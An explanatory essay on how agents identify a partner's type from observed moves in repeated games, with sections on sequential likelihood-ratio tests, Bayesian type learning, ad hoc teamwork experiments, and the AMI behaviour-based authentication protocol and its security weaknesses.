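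More forgiving members may not help much. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) point out in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* that the game may end before a partner forgives. They describe a hypothetical team leader who spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how to deal with her colleagues. The assistant keeps sending curt messages and dividing work unfairly, so the colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints. It never asks about them, and she gives up on it. The example shows how people can respond to a poor imitation by withholding the information needed to improve it.

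Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that, in games that go on forever, a partner can stop a learner from learning to cooperate even if the partner always remains willing to forgive.

In the first example, Bob is unforgiving. Alice has two actions and Bob has three. She gets 2 points if Bob matches her action, nothing if he picks the other one, and 1 point if he picks his third, safe action. One possible Bob plays the first action until Alice plays the second, and then plays safe forever. Another does the reverse. Whichever action Alice plays first, one of these Bobs would respond by playing safe forever. The best she can do is choose her first action by tossing a coin, which gives her an average of 1.5 points a round against either Bob, compared with 2 if she had known which one she faced.

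Now suppose Bob always forgives. If Alice sticks with any one action from now on, her long-run average will be the same whatever she did before. She and Bob each have N actions, and she gets 1 point if they match and nothing if they don't. Bob can still defeat her if he knows her learning algorithm:

- **If Alice eventually settles on one action,** Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches only one particular action, which he chose because she was unlikely to settle on it. She gets about 1/N points a round when she could have had 1.
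- **If Alice never stops experimenting,** Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for longer than that and would match her only afterwards. She nearly always switches too early, so she never finds out that patience would have paid.

Alice might also decide at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two cases to show that, for any algorithm Alice uses and any amount below ½((N − 2)/N)², there is a Bob who makes her average payoff fall short of the best fixed action's by at least that amount. The expression equals about 0.06 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred.

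This is a worst case, and few real partners would put in this much effort. Bob needs to know Alice's algorithm in detail, and if it is uncertain whether she will settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed against every forgiving partner that a computer can run. They suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to, such as expecting a large enough gain in payoff to justify a more complicated strategy.

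Alice has to assume that Bob is consistent, because she cannot verify it from his play. If Bob has the same payoffs as Alice and she settles on one action, he loses most of a point in every round by playing at random, so a consistent Bob would soon start to match her. But even after matching her for a thousand rounds, Bob could start playing at random in the next one.

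## How much observed behaviour does it take to identify a type?

An agent that shares no code with its partner can still learn the partner's type from ordinary moves. The number of moves it needs depends mostly on how differently the possible types behave.

Suppose the retailer's agent knows that the supplier's agent is one of two types. A reliable supplier delivers on time, which counts as cooperating, with probability 0.9, and a careless one with probability 0.6. Each delivery is independent of the others.

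An on-time delivery is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as probable from a reliable supplier as from a careless one. A late delivery is only 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as probable. The likelihood ratio for a series of deliveries is the product of these numbers. After two on-time deliveries, a late one and another on-time one, it is

1.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84.

This slightly favours the careless type, even though three of the four deliveries arrived on time.

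By Bayes' rule, the retailer multiplies its initial odds by the likelihood ratio. If it starts with even odds that the supplier is reliable, a ratio of 99 raises them to 99 to 1. Twelve on-time deliveries in a row are enough to reach that ratio.

### How fast does the evidence build up?

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each on-time delivery adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and each late one subtracts 1.386. If the supplier is reliable, the sum grows on average by

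0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 ≈ 0.226

per delivery. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two types. If P(a) is the probability that the true type takes action a, and Q(a) is the rival type's probability, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

If the supplier is careless, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311. This is larger than the divergence for the other type because a late delivery is stronger evidence than an on-time one, and a careless supplier makes more late deliveries.

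To reach 99 to 1, the sum must be at least ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the divergence gives an average of about 20 deliveries if the supplier is reliable and about 15 if it is careless. The true averages are closer to 21 and 16, because the last delivery usually takes the ratio somewhat past 99. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains a limit on this excess that the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1970. Here, the limit guarantees that the excess adds at most about 3 deliveries to the average for a reliable supplier and 8 for a careless one.

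Similar types take far longer to tell apart:

| True type cooperates | Rival type cooperates | Divergence | Moves to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.311 | 15 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.226 | 20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.105 | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | 125 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.011 | 420 |

The third row changes a lot if we swap the two types. A single defection rules out a type that never defects, and a partner that cooperates 90% of the time takes ten moves on average to defect for the first time.

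The starting odds matter too. If only one supplier in 100 is reliable, the retailer starts at 1 to 99 and needs a ratio of 99², or 9,801, to reach 99 to 1. That takes twice as many deliveries, about 41 on average.

### When should the observer stop?

In the 1940s Abraham Wald turned this calculation into a procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. With the thresholds used here, the retailer does the following after each delivery:

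1. It updates the likelihood ratio.
2. If the ratio is at least 99, it accepts the supplier as reliable.
3. If the ratio is at most 1/99, it rejects the supplier as careless.
4. Otherwise it waits for the next delivery.

Any series of deliveries that leads to acceptance is at least 99 times as probable from a reliable supplier as from a careless one. A careless supplier therefore has at most about a 1% chance of being accepted, and the same argument limits the chance of rejecting a reliable one.

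If the retailer had to choose the number of deliveries in advance, it would need 42 to keep both errors below 1%, and it would reject any supplier with ten or more late. The sequential test needs half as many on average, or fewer, because it stops early when the evidence is clear. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever type is true. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) derives bounds on the saving for a process observed continuously.

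The proof assumes that each type's moves are independent and have fixed probabilities. A type that reacts to earlier moves, such as Tit for Tat, breaks this assumption, but the observer can still calculate the ratio by using each type's probability of making each observed move, given the history before it.

The 1% error rate applies to careless suppliers but not to a cheat that delivers twelve orders on time and then takes payment for the thirteenth without delivering it, because such a cheat was not one of the two types.

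### What if there are many possible types?

With more than two types, the observer can compare every pair and accept a type once the ratio of its likelihood to each rival's passes a set threshold. Finding the best possible test is usually too hard, but Lorden proved in 1977, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, that this method comes extremely close to the lowest possible average number of observations when the permitted error rates are small and the thresholds are chosen well.

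The number of deliveries needed depends mostly on how closely the most similar rival type resembles the true one. If the retailer also considers a type that delivers on time 80% of the time, it needs about 125 deliveries instead of 20 to identify a supplier of the 90% type. Less similar rivals matter much less. Even if 999 rivals all behaved like the careless type and each was as likely at the start as the true one, about 51 deliveries would be enough.

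If the 80% and 90% types are both good enough, the retailer only has to distinguish them from the careless type, which takes about 50 deliveries for an 80% supplier.

### When do beliefs about types become correct?

A Bayesian observer gives every candidate type a prior probability and updates it after each move. Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players who do this in an infinitely repeated game will eventually predict future play accurately, as long as their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others use. If they also know their own payoffs and play the best reply to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

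A player's beliefs are compatible if they assign positive probability to everything that really has positive probability. One simple way to ensure this is for the player to give the other player's true policy some prior weight w, however small. The player then assigns every history at least w times its true probability, so the expected total divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of each next move is at most ln(1/w), no matter how long the game lasts.

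For example, if the true policy has a prior weight of one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9. Each prediction of a 60% cooperation rate when the true rate is 90% adds 0.226, so the observer can make predictions this bad for only about 30 moves on average. A smaller prior weight delays learning, but only a weight of zero can prevent it.

An observer can sometimes learn to predict a partner even if it initially gives the exact truth about that partner zero probability. For example, an observer that starts out thinking every cooperation rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 90%, but it still learns to predict a partner that cooperates at that rate.

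The condition is harder to meet when both players are learning. Each player's best reply depends on its own beliefs, and the other player must have considered that reply possible. Albrecht and colleagues cite results by John Nachbar and others showing that, in certain games, players cannot both predict correctly and play optimally given their beliefs.

An observer can also predict an agent's behaviour accurately without identifying its type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate after their partner cooperates. Each time the partner defects, one type has a 10% chance of switching to permanent defection and the other a 50% chance. If the partner's first defection triggers the switch, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the second type. The odds then stay at 5 to 1 because both types now always defect, so the observer predicts every later move correctly but never becomes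 sure which type it faces.

### Three ways of updating beliefs

Albrecht and colleagues compare three ways of combining the evidence from separate moves. All three assume that the list of candidates includes the true types.

The **product** method multiplies the probabilities of the observed moves under a given type, as in the supplier example. Albrecht and colleagues extend Kalai and Lehrer's result to this method, showing that the observer's predictions become correct if each agent keeps one type throughout and every candidate type has a positive prior.

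The product method can fail if an agent changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and an agent switches between the two types at random. Once the observer has seen both moves, both products are zero, because each type had zero probability of playing one of them. The observer then has no usable beliefs about the agent's type.

The **sum** method adds the probabilities instead. In this example, each type's total grows whenever the agent plays its move, so the observer correctly learns that the agent has each type half the time. But suppose an agent always plays A, and the observer is deciding between a type that always plays A and a type that plays A or B with equal probability. Each round adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's, so the observer's beliefs stay at two-thirds and one-third. The product method would soon make the observer almost certain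 that the agent is the first type.

The sum method does even worse with the two suppliers. If the supplier is careless, each delivery adds on average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 to the reliable type's total and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 to the careless type's. In the long run, the retailer therefore thinks the supplier is slightly more likely to be reliable than careless, and more deliveries won't correct this. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum method works if, on average over time, the types stop randomising and stop choosing the same moves as each other, but the two suppliers keep randomising between the same moves.

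The **correlated** method is for several agents whose types may depend on each other. Suppose two agents each play A or B and always have opposite types. The sum method treats the agents separately, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, although two of them never occur. The correlated method multiplies the agents' probabilities within each round and then adds up the rounds, so it arrives at 50% for each of the two combinations that do occur.

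This method works under the same conditions as the sum method but needs far more computation. With five other agents and ten candidate types for each, the observer has to track 100,000 combinations of types instead of 50 separate probabilities.

An observer could often avoid these problems by keeping the product method and adding the switching behaviour to the list as a separate type, "plays A or B at random each round".

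The product method can identify a type quickly if the observer has a good list of candidates. Albrecht and colleagues tested it in 78 simple games with two players and two actions each, giving the observer ten candidate types that always included the true one. The observer often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Its prior beliefs still affected its payoffs long afterwards, because they influenced its first moves and the other player reacted to those moves.

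### The likeliest type on the list may still be false

Real observers often can't be sure that the true type is on their list. Suppose the supplier follows a fixed schedule of three on-time deliveries and two late ones, over and over. After 15 deliveries, nine have been on time and six late, and the likelihood ratio is

1.5⁹ × 0.25⁶ ≈ 1/107.

The retailer is now more than 99% sure that the supplier is the careless type, which is late at random. But the supplier is following a schedule, and a retailer that noticed it could predict every delivery. The calculation shows only that the careless type explains the record much better than the reliable type does. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, one type on the list gets a high probability whenever the others fit the record much worse.

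Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a way to test one type without comparing it with others. The observer asks whether the type, if true, would plausibly have produced the moves it has seen. It does this in five steps:

1. It writes down the probabilities that the hypothesised type gave to the possible actions in each round, given the real history up to then.
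2. It draws an artificial series of moves from those probabilities.
3. It scores how well the real moves and the artificial moves fit the probabilities, and averages the difference in score over the rounds.
4. It draws N more artificial series and scores them in the same way. It then fits a curve to the results, to learn which differences are normal when the type is true.
5. It calculates a p-value, which is low if the real difference would be unusual under the type. It rejects the type if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01.

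The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. This matters early in a game, when there is too little data for the differences to form an ordinary bell curve.

One of their score functions divides the probability of the action the agent took by the probability of the most likely action, and averages this over the rounds. In their example, which has three actions and five rounds, the hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in the first round. The agent takes the second action, so it scores 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. It averages 0.47 over all five rounds, while an agent that followed the hypothesis would average about 0.81.

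The second score measures how much the hypothesis's probability for the chosen action typically differs from its probability for an action sampled from the hypothesis. The third compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say that the first score is highest on average for the true hypothesis, and that the second is too when there are two actions. This can't be right, because a hypothesis that makes all actions equally likely gets the maximum score of 1 on both, whatever the agent does. With just these scores, alone or together, the test could never reject the hypothesis that an agent tosses a fair coin, even if the agent always defects. The third score would allow the test to reject it.

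None of the three scores would distinguish the supplier with the fixed schedule from the careless type. When the hypothesis gives the same probabilities in every round, all three scores depend only on how often each action occurs, and the supplier's 60% matches the careless type exactly. The retailer would need another score, such as one that counts how often one late delivery follows another.

The p-value is also unusual because it is the height of the fitted curve at the observed difference divided by the curve's greatest height, whereas an ordinary p-value is an area under the curve. For a symmetrical bell curve, a single check with a threshold of 0.01 on this measure rejects a true type only about 0.24% of the time. An observer that checks after every move has many more chances to reject a true type by accident.

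### How well does the test work?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents that chose at random, with probabilities that changed every round. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, and gave the observer a correct hypothesis in half and a wrong one in the rest. They repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 actions and with N set to 10, 50 and 100.

With N = 50, the observer's verdict was right in nearly 100% of rounds for most combinations of scores. The third score alone did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because the action frequencies of any two of these random agents become equal in the long run. Adding either of the other scores largely fixed this, though the second and third together needed much more evidence when there were many actions. Raising N from 10 to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and raising it further to 100 added almost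 nothing. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

The accuracy figures are the share of rounds with the right verdict. They don't show how often the observer rejected a true hypothesis at least once in 10,000 rounds, which matters if one rejection ends the relationship for good.

The results were worse for agents that react to their partner. The researchers used the same 78 games and three kinds of agent: decision trees, neural networks, and a mixed group that aims for an agreed sequence of moves and may punish deviations. The observer usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones.

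More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. Each decision tree based its move on its partner's last three moves. An observer that always cooperates sees how the tree responds to only one of the eight possible combinations, so it can't reject a hypothesis that is wrong only about the other seven. When the observer played at random instead, accuracy rose substantially, especially for decision trees. It stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which differed only very slightly in their probabilities. An observer may do better than random play by deliberately choosing moves that test the agent.

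### Robots that judge each other's driving

Observers may also see only part of the situation an agent is responding to. *Towards a Society of Robots* (Bicchi, Fagiolini and Pallottino, 2010) discusses how large numbers of different robots could live under common rules and work together to detect those that break them. *Decentralized Classification in Societies of Autonomous and Heterogenous Robots* (Martini, Fagiolini and colleagues) describes how one robot can work out which rules a neighbour follows without seeing everything around that neighbour.

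Their main example is a three-lane motorway with three classes of vehicle, which they call species. Right-hand drivers keep right and overtake on the left. Left-hand drivers do the reverse, and emergency vehicles may overtake on either side. Every robot knows all three sets of rules and classifies a neighbour in two steps:

1. **Predict.** For each class, the robot works out which manoeuvres the rules allow in the neighbour's position. If it can't see some part of the road, it assumes that a vehicle may or may not be there, and it keeps every manoeuvre that either possibility would allow.
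2. **Exclude.** It compares these manoeuvres with the neighbour's actual path, and rules out a class if none of them comes close enough.

In a simulation with five vehicles, an emergency vehicle moved left to pass a slower one. Left-hand drivers move left only to return to a free lane, so observers that saw the slower vehicle could rule out that type. They couldn't yet tell whether the passing vehicle was a right-hand driver or an emergency vehicle. After it later passed another vehicle on the right, two of the three observers correctly identified it as an emergency vehicle. The third still couldn't, because part of the relevant road was outside its view.

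Martini and colleagues used the same method for simulated ants from two colonies. Ants from one colony move around prey they can't carry, while ants from the other stop in front of it. An ant that began with no information about its neighbours eventually classified all of them correctly.

Excluding classes has an advantage over comparing likelihoods: a neighbour that breaks every known set of rules ends up with no class, so the robot can treat it as faulty or as an intruder. The robot will also never exclude the true class because of something it couldn't see, as long as its models and measurements are accurate. But a single bad measurement can permanently exclude the true class. The method also assumes that a neighbour never changes class.

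Martini and colleagues suggest letting observers share what they see, which would have helped the third observer. Sharing would also let a dishonest robot send false reports about its neighbours.

### Recognising a teammate in time to help

AI researchers study a cooperative version of the problem called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with partners it has never met. Effort spent identifying them takes away from the task. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) measured this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. They trained five types of teammate, such as one focused on filling pots and another on fetching plates, and a matching partner policy for each type.

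The agent watched its teammate for the first 20 of 400 time steps, guessed the type and switched to the matching policy. The researchers turned each teammate's behaviour into a short description, including how long it stayed near each part of the kitchen. They then compared four ways of guessing:

- logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to the measurements;
- PLASTIC, an established method that uses Bayesian updating like the product method above;
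- the language model GPT-5, with a summary of how each type typically behaves;
- GPT-5 with the same summary and the five most similar examples from earlier games.

The table gives the accuracy of the guesses, followed by the average score for the whole game. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
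| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| GPT-5 with summary | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| Told the type at the start | 188 | 272 | 188 |

The examples clearly helped GPT-5. The case for using a language model at all is weaker, since logistic regression scored higher in two of the three kitchens. The averages come from only five runs and many of them varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

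A better guess about a teammate's type didn't always lead to a better score. In Asymmetric Advantage, GPT-5 with examples guessed most accurately but scored lower than an agent that never adapted to its teammate (182 compared with 190). In Coordination Ring, it identified 96% of teammates but scored 42 points less than an agent that knew the type from the start. The 20 steps of watching are only 5% of the game, but Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair can struggle to break a bad pattern once it has formed.

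They also varied the length of the watching period in Coordination Ring. Guesses were hardly better than chance after five steps and almost always right after 20. Watching for 40 or 80 steps lowered the score, because the agent spent longer playing the wrong policy.

A teammate's type is harder to identify when the task is also uncertain, because its moves reflect both its type and its goal. *RecBayes* (2025) tests agents that have to identify the team, the task or both while seeing only part of the game. For example, one team might head for the nearest target and another for the most valuable one, but the two teams look the same when the nearest target is also the most valuable.

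An agent that recognises a newcomer's group can use what it learned from other members, so it may need to see much less of the newcomer's behaviour. *PACT* (2025) starts from evidence that people who learn a convention with one partner expect it to work with others from the same social group, but not with members of other groups. Its training method gives similar internal representations to agents that share conventions and keeps the representations of different groups apart.

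All five teammate types in the Overcooked experiment were on the agent's list, so the results don't show what would happen with a type that wasn't. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that type-based methods need designers to supply the list and a policy for every type on it. One alternative is to estimate what a partner can do. A retailer could estimate how many orders a supplier can fill in a week without knowing how the supplier's agent makes decisions, but the estimate wouldn't show whether the supplier intends to fill them.

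## Can a way of playing serve as a password?

An observer usually has to discover how an agent behaves to identify its type. But if the observer already knows exactly how the genuine agent behaves, and nobody else does, the agent can prove its identity by the way it plays. Ahmed, Hanna and Albrecht (2020) turned this idea into a protocol called Authentication via Multi-Agent Interaction (AMI) in *Quantum-Secure Authentication via Abstract Multi-Agent Interaction*. They published a revised version with Elliot Fosong in 2021.

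In AMI, a client wants to log in to a server, and the two share a secret policy. They do the following:

1. Each picks a number from 1 to n without seeing the other's current choice, and sends it.
2. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, such as 200. The client chooses its moves with the secret policy, and the server uses a policy of its own.
3. The server tests whether the client's moves fit the secret policy.

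The moves have no payoffs and no meaning outside the protocol. Here is a tiny secret policy with three actions, in which the client reacts only to the server's last move:

| Server's last move | Client plays 1 | Client plays 2 | Client plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If the server plays 2, 3 and 1, the client might respond with 2, 3 and 2. The policy gives these three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. An eavesdropper sees the moves but not the probabilities.

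After a successful login, the client and the server can each join these probabilities into a string and hash it to get a session key, which encrypts the rest of their conversation. Someone who thought the first probability was 0.79 would get a completely different key. An imitator whose policy is close but not exact may therefore pass the test and still be unable to produce the key.

Both sides then change the policy by shuffling each row's entries separately, using the session key to determine the shuffle. The first row might become 10%, 70%, 20%. An eavesdropper's records of earlier sessions are then out of date. The change is also meant to provide forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's policy can't use it to decrypt yesterday's conversations. Both sides have to make the change, or the server will reject the real client next time.

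### How well did it keep impostors out?

In the main experiments, each policy was a decision tree that chose one of ten actions based on the other player's last five moves. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of five moves, so each policy amounted to a table like the one above with 100,000 rows. Ahmed and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of clients and servers, with 1,000 histories for each pair.

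The server used Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, which checks whether moves fit one hypothesised policy. This suits a server that knows the genuine policy but can't list every policy an impostor might use. It rejected a client if the p-value was below 0.1. The researchers tried three kinds of attacker:

- A **random attacker** plays a randomly generated policy of the same kind.
- A **replay attacker** repeats the client's moves from a recorded session.
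- A **model-fitting attacker** counts how often the client chose each action in each row during recorded sessions, and plays the policy that best fits those counts.

Genuine clients passed about 90% of the time. With 50 or more moves, the test rejected all three kinds of attacker. Replaying old moves fails because the server plays differently each time, so the recorded responses no longer match its moves.

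A longer session doesn't help genuine clients, because the threshold of 0.1 fixes their rejection rate. The server could let them try again, which would reduce the chance of rejection to about 1% if the two results are independent.

In the 2020 version, genuine clients passed more often than the expected 90%, which the researchers attributed to chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test defines the p-value in an unusual way, which may also have contributed. On a symmetrical bell curve, a threshold of 0.1 under that definition would reject only about 3% of genuine clients.

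The model-fitting attacker does better with more data. With sessions of 200 moves, it needed at least 500 recorded sessions to make a real dent in the server's accuracy. That is roughly what we should expect from the size of the table, since 500 sessions of 200 moves contain 100,000 moves, or one for each row on average. If the server's moves are close to random, the attacker's coverage grows as follows:

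| Sessions recorded | Rows seen at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

After 500 sessions, the attacker has seen most of the rows it knows about only once or twice. It can still imitate the client fairly well in those rows if the client strongly favours one action in each. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers made the client's moves quite predictable so that the server could recognise it sooner, but this also helps an eavesdropper.

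A larger set of actions makes the attack harder. The table has 3,125 rows with five actions and 3.2 million with 20. Attackers also needed more recordings when there were more actions.

An attacker can combine hundreds of recordings in this way only if the client keeps the same policy. If the policy changes after every successful session, each one reveals at most 200 rows of a policy that the client will never use again in that form.

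### Choosing moves that expose impostors

Suppose an impostor has copied all but one row of the client's policy. After the server plays 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, the client would play 2 but the impostor plays 1. If the server picks each move at random from ten actions, any five moves in a row have a 1 in 100,000 chance of forming this sequence. A server that knew about the error could play the sequence immediately.

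A move chosen because different types would respond to it differently is called a probe. Real servers don't know where an impostor will go wrong, but they can steer play towards rows where the client is easy to tell from an impostor. For example, suppose there are five actions and an impostor picks among them at random. In a row where the client also picks at random, the server learns nothing. In a row where the client plays one action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, the impostor's move adds on average

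0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.33

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio against it. About 14 visits to such rows would be enough to reach 99 to 1.

Ahmed and colleagues trained servers to find good probes by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to rewards. The server played sessions of 50 moves, with five actions to choose from, against 100 randomly generated attackers. After each session it received a reward of 1 minus the p-value, so it learned to make impostors look as unlike the client as possible. The researchers repeated this for ten clients, training for 5 million steps each time, and tested each server on 100 new attackers.

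The trained servers needed on average 70% fewer steps than a server that moved at random to bring the p-value below 0.1, and 79% fewer to bring it below 0.05. The researchers used less predictable clients here than in the main experiments, which gave the trained servers more room to improve.

These gains apply only to random attackers. They might be smaller for an attacker that had already learned which rows the server tends to visit. If a trained server kept returning to the same 1,000 rows, five recorded sessions of 200 moves would cover each row once on average. The 2020 version also proposes training the server to keep its moves unpredictable, which would make its habits harder to learn. Shorter sessions also help because they give an eavesdropper less to record.

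The server doesn't need retraining when the client's policy changes. It has the mapping used to shuffle the actions, so it can translate the client's moves back to the original labels and keep using the same probes.

Fewer moves also save time. Two machines in the same region took 28 milliseconds for 50 moves and 112 milliseconds for 200. Each move depends on the previous ones, so the machines can't send them all at once. If each message took 50 milliseconds to arrive, 200 moves would take at least ten seconds.

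### Probing when the moves matter

AMI's server loses only time by probing, but an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma may lose points. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) studied agents that model their opponent in the repeated game and found that exploration could significantly improve the agents' results.

A year later, *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) described an agent that assigns probabilities to several models of its opponent. The agent looks ahead and values each action for both its long-run payoff and what it would reveal about the opponent. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than other ways of exploring.

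For example, suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play Always Cooperate or Tit for Tat, and each round again has a 90% chance of leading to another. The agent expects 30 points if it always cooperates and 32 if it always defects. It could instead defect twice, then keep defecting if its partner cooperated in the second round and otherwise cooperate from then on. This plan earns 50 points against Always Cooperate and about 28 against Tit for Tat, or 39 on average. It would backfire against grim trigger.

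### Is the secret really hard to learn?

AMI's designers wanted an alternative to public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. They conjecture that working out a policy from a few observations would be hard even for a quantum computer. They haven't proved this by reducing it to an established hard problem, as Balfanz and colleagues did for their handshake. *MAGIQ* (2026), a system for governing AI agents that is also designed to withstand quantum computers, claims provable security.

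In support of the conjecture, Ahmed and colleagues point out that modelling another agent as a deterministic finite automaton is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical ones. Researchers had also worked on the attacker's task long before AMI. *Shaul Markovitch's Papers* summarises a 1996 algorithm that infers an opponent's automaton from its behaviour, and Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein also studied the problem in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*.

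The result about automata is also irrelevant to the decision trees in the experiments. An attacker who knows that the client looks at the server's last five moves can fill in the table by counting. This takes hardly any computation, so the only obstacle is a lack of data.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) compare AMI to information-theoretic security, which doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. This is a better argument, since no computer can recover information that the moves don't contain. The argument holds only if attackers can't get much data and the policy is truly random.

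An attacker could get more data by pretending to be the server. If only the server checks the client, the client will respond to anyone. The false server could play a sequence that visits every row, claiming after each session that the login had failed and asking the client to try again. It would see all 100,000 rows in a little over 500 sessions of 200 moves. The policy would stay the same throughout because it changes only after a success. AMI also has a mutual mode in which the client checks the server, but the client still makes all its moves before it reaches a verdict. The client should therefore limit the number of failed attempts. None of the three attackers in the experiments could choose the server's moves.

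The policy may also be less random than it looks. A program can generate all 100,000 rows from a single starting number, called a seed. In *PyAMI*, the researchers' open-source implementation, agents in groups without a central server generate their policies from seeds that typically equal their ID numbers (0, 1 and 2). This may be fine for a demonstration, but anyone with the code could reproduce the policies. Even a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an attacker could check each of them against one recorded session.

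A long random seed would prevent this attack. But then the client and the server would share a long random key, which they could use much more simply. The server could send a random challenge, and the client could return a hash of the challenge and the key. The 2022 overview says that existing protocols based on shared keys also rely on number theory, but this hash-based protocol doesn't. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's search algorithm, would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. So it is unclear what AMI adds, other than a new way to study how agents can model each other.

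### Can the server check a policy without storing it?

A server that stores every client's policy is an attractive target, because a thief who copies its files can pass as any client. The researchers tried to avoid this by training a neural network to distinguish genuine sessions from false ones, so that the server doesn't need the policy during a login.

The 2020 experiments used only three actions to limit the amount of training data, and the network was less accurate than the statistical test on both genuine clients and impostors. In the 2022 overview, Ahmed and colleagues report that they also trained a network against a second one that learned to imitate the client, which should prepare the first network for better impostors than random ones.

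But the server still needs the exact policy to compute the session key. A thief who stole the network could also adjust an imitation until the network accepted it.

### Using secret policies in a group

AMI can also authenticate a whole group. Each member has its own policy, which responds to the moves of all the others. Every member knows all the policies, which are secret from outsiders. The members play together and test each other, then compute a common session key from all the policies.

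This shows that the players know the group's secrets, but it doesn't show which member is which. Any member can play another member's policy, and a thief who breaks into one agent can impersonate all of them. *PyAMI* also has a centralised version, in which ordinary agents share secrets only with a central server. This limits what a thief can learn from one agent, but all the agents have to trust the server.

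False rejections also become more common in larger groups. If each genuine agent independently passes 90% of the time, all members pass 73% of the time in a group of three and 35% of the time in a group of ten. A larger group would need a lower threshold, and probably more moves to keep rejecting impostors reliably.

### What does a pass show about the agent?

As with the cryptographic handshakes, passing shows only that a client can use the secret or, in this case, a good imitation of it. The retailer still doesn't know whether the supplier's agent will deliver the goods.

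The retailer might avoid this problem by using the supplier's ordinary trading behaviour as the password, so that passing the test would be evidence of how the supplier trades. But every customer would then see part of the password. The retailer also wants a supplier whose behaviour is easy to predict, and predictable behaviour makes a poor password because others can guess it.

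## When can observation not settle an agent's type?

A supplier whose behaviour looks perfectly predictable may still act differently in a new situation. Two types are observationally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every situation the observer has seen or can bring about. More data of the same kind won't separate them, because every new move is equally probable under both types and so leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

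### Situations that never come up

Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and grim trigger look the same to an agent that always cooperates. The agent could separate them by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If its partner cooperates in the second round, the partner is playing Always Cooperate, and the agent can defect from then on. Otherwise the agent cooperates again in the third round. Tit for Tat returns to cooperation in that round, but grim trigger keeps defecting, so the agent defects against grim trigger from then on. The table shows the expected points if each round again has a 90% chance of leading to another.

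| Partner | Agent never probes | Agent probes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 48.2 | +18.2 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 12.3 | −17.7 |

If the three types are equally likely, the probe averages 29.9 points, so it isn't quite worth making. It is worth making only if Always Cooperate is somewhat more likely than grim trigger, and only for an agent willing to exploit a partner that never retaliates. An honest retailer would cooperate with all three types anyway, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces.

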